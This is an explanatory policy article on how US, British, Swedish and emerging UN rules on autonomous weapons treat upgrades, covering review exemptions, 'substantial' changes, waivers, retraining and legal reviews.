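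Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 update, told reporters that it "lays out requirements" rather than banning any type of weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that one of these requirements, "appropriate levels of human judgment," has never been clearly defined.

### Weapons that skip the review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

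- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant to work autonomously
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same supervised way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

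The directive excludes some equipment, including mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand. An unarmed scout drone that finds targets for an armed one is therefore excluded, even if the scout's recognition model causes the armed drone to attack the wrong truck.

A weapon with several modes needs the review if any of them is autonomous and not exempt. If American forces bought a missile like Brimstone, a mode that follows a laser spot would not trigger the review, but a radar mode in which the missile picks its own targets would.

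Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the Pentagon's normal approval process. The armed services can ask a working group of Pentagon officials whether a weapon needs the senior review. The directive also calls for a written record when a weapon falls under one of the exemptions.

Defensive weapons face fast attacks and usually have a crew nearby, so their exemption is understandable. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were also defending against missiles. Under the present directive, an upgrade to a similar system would probably be exempt, even if it changed classification criteria like those that led the software to label one of the jets, a British Tornado, a missile.

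### Three upgrades under the rules

A modified weapon can need the senior review for two reasons. If the change turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, it needs both approvals unless one of the exemptions applies. If the Pentagon has already approved the weapon as autonomous, the weapon returns for review only if at least one of five things differs substantially from the approved version:

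- its algorithms
- its missions
- the environments it is meant for
- its targets
- the countermeasures the Pentagon expects from an enemy

Sensor hardware isn't on the list, so a new sensor matters only if it affects one of the five items that are. The table applies the rules to three upgrades of the example munition.

| Upgrade | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera, with the operator still choosing each target | No | The munition remains semi-autonomous |
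| Software that lets the munition choose targets | Yes, twice | It becomes an autonomous weapon that nobody has approved |
| New seeker on a version already approved as autonomous | Depends | Officials must judge whether the change is substantial |

The thermal camera doesn't need the senior review, although it removed two of the conditions under which the munition would abort. The camera still needs tests and a legal review, because the directive also requires legal reviews of modifications to semi-autonomous weapons. The exemption from senior review would end if engineers added a fallback mode in which the munition searches for a new target after losing both the marked one and its radio link, because that mode would be autonomous even if it were rarely used.

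Target-choosing software is the clearest case, but the timing of the first approval is uncertain because formal development in smaller programmes begins after a preliminary design review, a formal check of the early design. A team that writes an update in six weeks may never hold one. The second approval has a firmer deadline, since it must come before anyone puts the software into operational use. Commanders in the field must also make sure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without approval. Under the directive, a unit can't lawfully switch on a setting that would do this just because the software is already installed.

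The new seeker is harder to classify. Suppose the approved munition finds vehicles with a daylight camera, and engineers replace the camera with a radar seeker. The radar needs its own recognition model, which changes the algorithms. It also works in fog, which may add an environment. The enemy will respond with metal reflectors instead of painted plywood. Three of the five items have changed, so a new review seems necessary.

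A better camera of the same type could change the risk and still escape review, because the algorithms, missions, environments, targets and countermeasures could all remain as approved. Suppose the camera doubles the distance at which the munition can recognise a vehicle, from one kilometre on each side of its path to two. For every kilometre it flies, the munition then searches four square kilometres instead of two. In countryside with one tractor for every two square kilometres, it passes two tractors per kilometre instead of one, which gives it twice as many chances to mistake a tractor for a tank.

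### What counts as substantial

The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference, but it requires changes large enough to put the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved". An approval for tracked vehicles in open desert by day leaves little room for upgrades, while one for armoured vehicles in any terrain and weather might cover years of them. A service that expects to keep improving a weapon therefore has a good reason to ask for a broad approval at the start.

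Small changes can also add up. If each of five updates lets the munition search an area 20 per cent larger than before, none may look substantial, but together they make the area about two and a half times as large. The directive compares the modified weapon with the version that officials approved, not with the previous update, so the fifth update should in principle lead to a review, provided someone is keeping track of the total change.

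The directive also leaves open whether a retrained model counts as a new algorithm. Retraining can change only the numbers inside a neural network and leave the program that runs it untouched. An engineer might call the result the same algorithm with new data, but a tester who has found negative flips (inputs the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong) might reasonably call it a new algorithm.

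A change in the enemy's behaviour can trigger senior review only if the weapon has been modified. New decoys can make an unmodified munition much more dangerous without sending it back for that review, although they may still require new tests.

The service that owns the weapon will usually judge first whether a change is substantial, and it may also be in a hurry to field the upgrade. The directive provides for written records of the four exemptions, but not of a decision that an earlier approval still covers an upgraded weapon. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon discloses little about individual reviews, so outsiders can't check these judgements.

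Some upgrades also change how weapons behave without modifying the weapons themselves. If one command program assigns targets to 200 drones, an update to that program can change what all 200 attack, even though each drone remains as approved. The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right is partly aimed at this problem. Under that proposal, the update would at least raise the question of whether the program's algorithms had changed substantially.

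### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Any of the three under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may ask for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain.

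The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the U.S. defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and give its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The law also applies to any replacement for the 2023 directive, and it adds legal reviews to the existing reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons.

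Congress receives the notice after the decision, and the 30-day rule covers only waivers. If a service concludes that its new seeker is not a substantial change, it needs no waiver, and this rule does not require it to notify Congress. A new directive that sent fewer weapons to senior review would also reduce the number of notices, even if the army fielded the same weapons.

### The overdue rewrite

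In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review of the directive every year.

The memorandum gives few instructions for the new text. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This is a demanding standard for a recognition model. To verify that upgraded weapons meet it, the Pentagon would have to test them on data unlike their training data.

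A clause in the White House memorandum calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is meant to stop suppliers from switching systems off, but it would also prevent a company from sending a retrained model to thousands of drones overnight without telling the army. The memorandum does not specify which modifications are material, much as the directive does not specify which are substantial.

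Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that the rewrite may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons while keeping a requirement for a human in the loop for lethal ones. The 2023 directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement, but not a human in the loop. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing the area and time of an attack that the weapon then carries out by itself. Requiring a person to approve each lethal strike would therefore be stricter than the present rule.

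The Pentagon is also changing which organisations will buy and field these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and officials planned to talk to Congress by the end of December about its proposed powers to buy weapons. The 2023 directive lists who must submit weapons for senior review, including the heads of the armed services and the commander of special operations forces, but it predates the new command and doesn't name it. If the command gets to develop its own weapons, the rewritten directive should make clear who submits them for review.

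### What Congress may add

According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. Autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, fall back safely to manual control and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft matters mainly because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without a vote but can't rewrite a law.

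The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be its most useful provision for upgraded weapons. If an update made a drone lock on to tractors, but operators aborted every attack in time, there would be no damage to investigate. A record of near misses could still reveal the pattern before the same software was installed in a weapon that nobody supervises.

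The draft would have the Pentagon's test office make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June would tell the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the department. Liang described the Senate provisions' final passage as uncertain.

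### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has already sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a memo dated 28 September 2026, told officials to treat delays in approving these weapons as an operational risk. Many of these weapons are probably exempt from the senior review because they defend bases under an operator's supervision. For those that are exempt, safety and legal reviews are among the main remaining checks.

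*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) summarises the new rules:

- The armed services don't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials draw on earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions.
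- They can give interim or conditional approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- Anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing to a counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401.
- If nobody decides within 30 days, the requester informs the defense secretary's office.

Most of this is sensible for an unchanged weapon. If the Army has shown that a net-firing interceptor is safe to store and launch, the Navy gains little by repeating the work. The rule on repeat reviews is less helpful for an upgrade, because a safety review is one of the main ways to find out whether a change creates a new risk. Suppose a software update makes a gun's tracker accept slower targets so that it can follow hovering drones. The engineers may see no new risk until someone asks whether the tracker could also follow birds, kites or a paraglider near the fence.

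Moving a weapon to a new location can matter as much as adding a new part. An interceptor that worked well at a desert base may be dangerous beside a civilian airport, and officials have to decide whether both settings count as the same use. The memo doesn't change the rules for operating these weapons or authorise compromises on public safety. According to *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026), a November pact among five federal departments also includes a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment.

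Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo dated 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel for programmes such as the office for unmanned systems. Williams (2026) reported the creation of that office in July in *Under new management*. The corrected version also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with the deputy's help. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes, and it is unclear whether the fielding review has been cancelled or has only lost its coordinator.

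Sending legal reviews through the task force could help lawyers reach consistent decisions, but it also involves a body whose job is to remove delays. A lawyer who needs another week to examine a retrained model now has to weigh the extra time against being recorded by the task force as a source of risk.

### Speed and strictness

Slow approvals can lead to deaths, as slow testing can. The White House argues that earlier administrations held back useful AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors fielded autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also expects AI to make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Adam Scher, the counter-drone task force's spokesman, similarly defends the autumn memo as a way of "treating administrative delay as risk".

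A made-up example shows when that argument works. Suppose a base has a 2 per cent chance each month of a serious drone attack that a new weapon would stop. A three-month review then exposes the base to about a 6 per cent chance of such an attack. The review is worth the wait if it has a 10 per cent chance of preventing an equally serious accident, such as shooting down a friendly helicopter, but not if that chance is 1 per cent. A ten-day review reduces the risk of an attack during the wait to about 0.7 per cent, so cutting the time is an improvement as long as the shorter review still finds the fault.

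Approvers therefore need both numbers, but the autumn rules give them a reason to think mainly about one. An official who delays must record the risk of inaction. The published summary mentions no similar form for the risk of approving a weapon too soon. Adding one would be easy and would make the records more useful when something went wrong.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, argued for stricter review in a letter to Hegseth a week after the president's memorandum. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also argued that other countries might withdraw the bases and overflight rights American forces depend on if an autonomous weapon killed their citizens. An enemy could therefore gain more by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's village than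 by destroying the weapon.

This argument applies especially well to upgrades. An enemy that has captured an older version of a munition may know how to deceive its camera. With a new seeker, both the enemy and the army's testers have to start again. If the army fields the seeker after a short review, the enemy may be the first to study its weaknesses seriously.

More review doesn't necessarily make a modified weapon safer, because senior officials mainly see what the services and testers give them. If nobody has tested the recognition model on ambulances, more approvals won't reveal how it labels them. A strict process can also encourage a service to describe a large change as a series of small ones, or to keep using an old weapon with well-known faults. It would be better to match the review to the change. A new battery connector could be approved quickly, while a change to what the weapon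 attacks would get a full review even when the weapon is needed urgently.

Small Wars Journal describes the president's memorandum as a bet that the military can pursue speed and safety in parallel, instead of making a weapon pass one check after another. Some work can be done this way. Lawyers and testers can join a project at the start, examine early versions and have most of their questions answered by the time the upgrade is ready. The final tests still have to wait for the finished upgrade, because they must cover the version the army will field.

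### Legal review of a modification

Many countries have a separate duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules.

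A legal reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. For a rifle, the reviewer can answer most of these questions from the design. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the answer to the last question depends on how well the software performs. A description of a neural network doesn't show whether it can distinguish an ambulance from an armoured carrier, so the reviewer needs test results for the places and conditions where the army plans to use the weapon.

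Article 36 doesn't mention modifications. The 2006 guide to weapon reviews from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, covers existing weapons when a modification alters their function, as well as weapons modified after an earlier review. The guide isn't binding, and a literal reading could require a review for even trivial changes. In practice, the need for a new review depends on whether the change could alter an answer that the earlier review gave.

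The three upgrades also need different legal reviews. The thermal camera needs at least a short one, because an operator who attacks by heat alone can't see a red cross painted on a roof. The lawyer might approve the camera on condition that crews check any target near protected buildings in daylight images before attacking. Software that chooses targets needs a full review, because the earlier review assumed that a person would recognise each target. The new seeker needs a full review if it changes how reliably the munition distinguishes lawful targets from other objects, even if Pentagon officials decide the change is too small for a senior review.

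Retraining is harder, because engineers may do it every few weeks. A full legal review each time would be impractical, but with no review the weapon would run a model the lawyers never approved. One workable solution is for the first review to allow retraining as long as the target categories stay the same and the model raises no more false alarms than before on a withheld set of civilian vehicles, with ambulances counted separately. A model that failed either condition would return for legal review. The army would also have to turn off any function that lets the model keep learning in combat, since otherwise every flight could carry a different version.

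A favourable review doesn't make every later attack lawful. Firing an approved munition into a crowded market would still be unlawful if the expected civilian deaths were excessive. The protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority of states are known to carry them out regularly. Outsiders therefore rarely learn whether a government treated an upgrade as a new weapon.

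### Britain and Sweden

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a broader set of rules for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rules cover AI in weapons and elsewhere in the armed forces, throughout its working life. Each major part of the defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks, and the more serious the risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it, up to ministers. Military lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews separately.

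The British and American rules therefore depend on different features of an upgrade. The American senior review depends on whether the weapon can choose targets by itself, so a recognition model that only draws boxes on an operator's screen doesn't trigger it. Under JSP 936 the same model needs an assessment, because it is AI that influences an attack. The British approach seems the better starting point, given how readily some people follow automated advice. A simple autonomous weapon that attacks any radar on a certain frequency would need the American review, but it might contain no machine learning and raise fewer questions under JSP 936.

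The American rules are more specific than the British ones about who signs off and when. A British team has more freedom to match the process to the risk, but the outcome depends more on the team's first assessment. If the team rates a new seeker as a minor change, nobody senior may ever review it. The word "substantially" in the American rules creates much the same weakness.

Sweden's published rules deal with modifications more directly. A 2007 ordinance requires defence authorities to report projects for new or modified weapons to a government-appointed delegation, so the organisation that wants an upgrade doesn't decide alone whether it is legal. If the delegation finds a legal problem, it can urge the authority to change the design, restrict how troops use the weapon or consider a different one. The delegation examines compliance with international law, so its review doesn't replace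 a technical check on whether an update made the weapon less reliable.

### The UN decision

International rules may eventually set a common minimum standard. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

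Under the decision, governments will work on a text, but the decision doesn't define when a modified weapon counts as a new one. Until governments reach an agreement, existing law, including Article 36 for the states bound by it, and national rules still apply to upgrades.

How much future rules achieve could depend on whether they cover modifications. If the rules apply only when a weapon first enters service, a government could field a drone that needs an operator's approval for every strike, then remove that requirement a year later with a software update. Rules that apply to each version would close this gap but would need a workable test for which changes matter. Inspectors would also find it hard to check compliance, because two drones with identical cameras, motors and warheads can differ only in whether their software requires an operator's approval.
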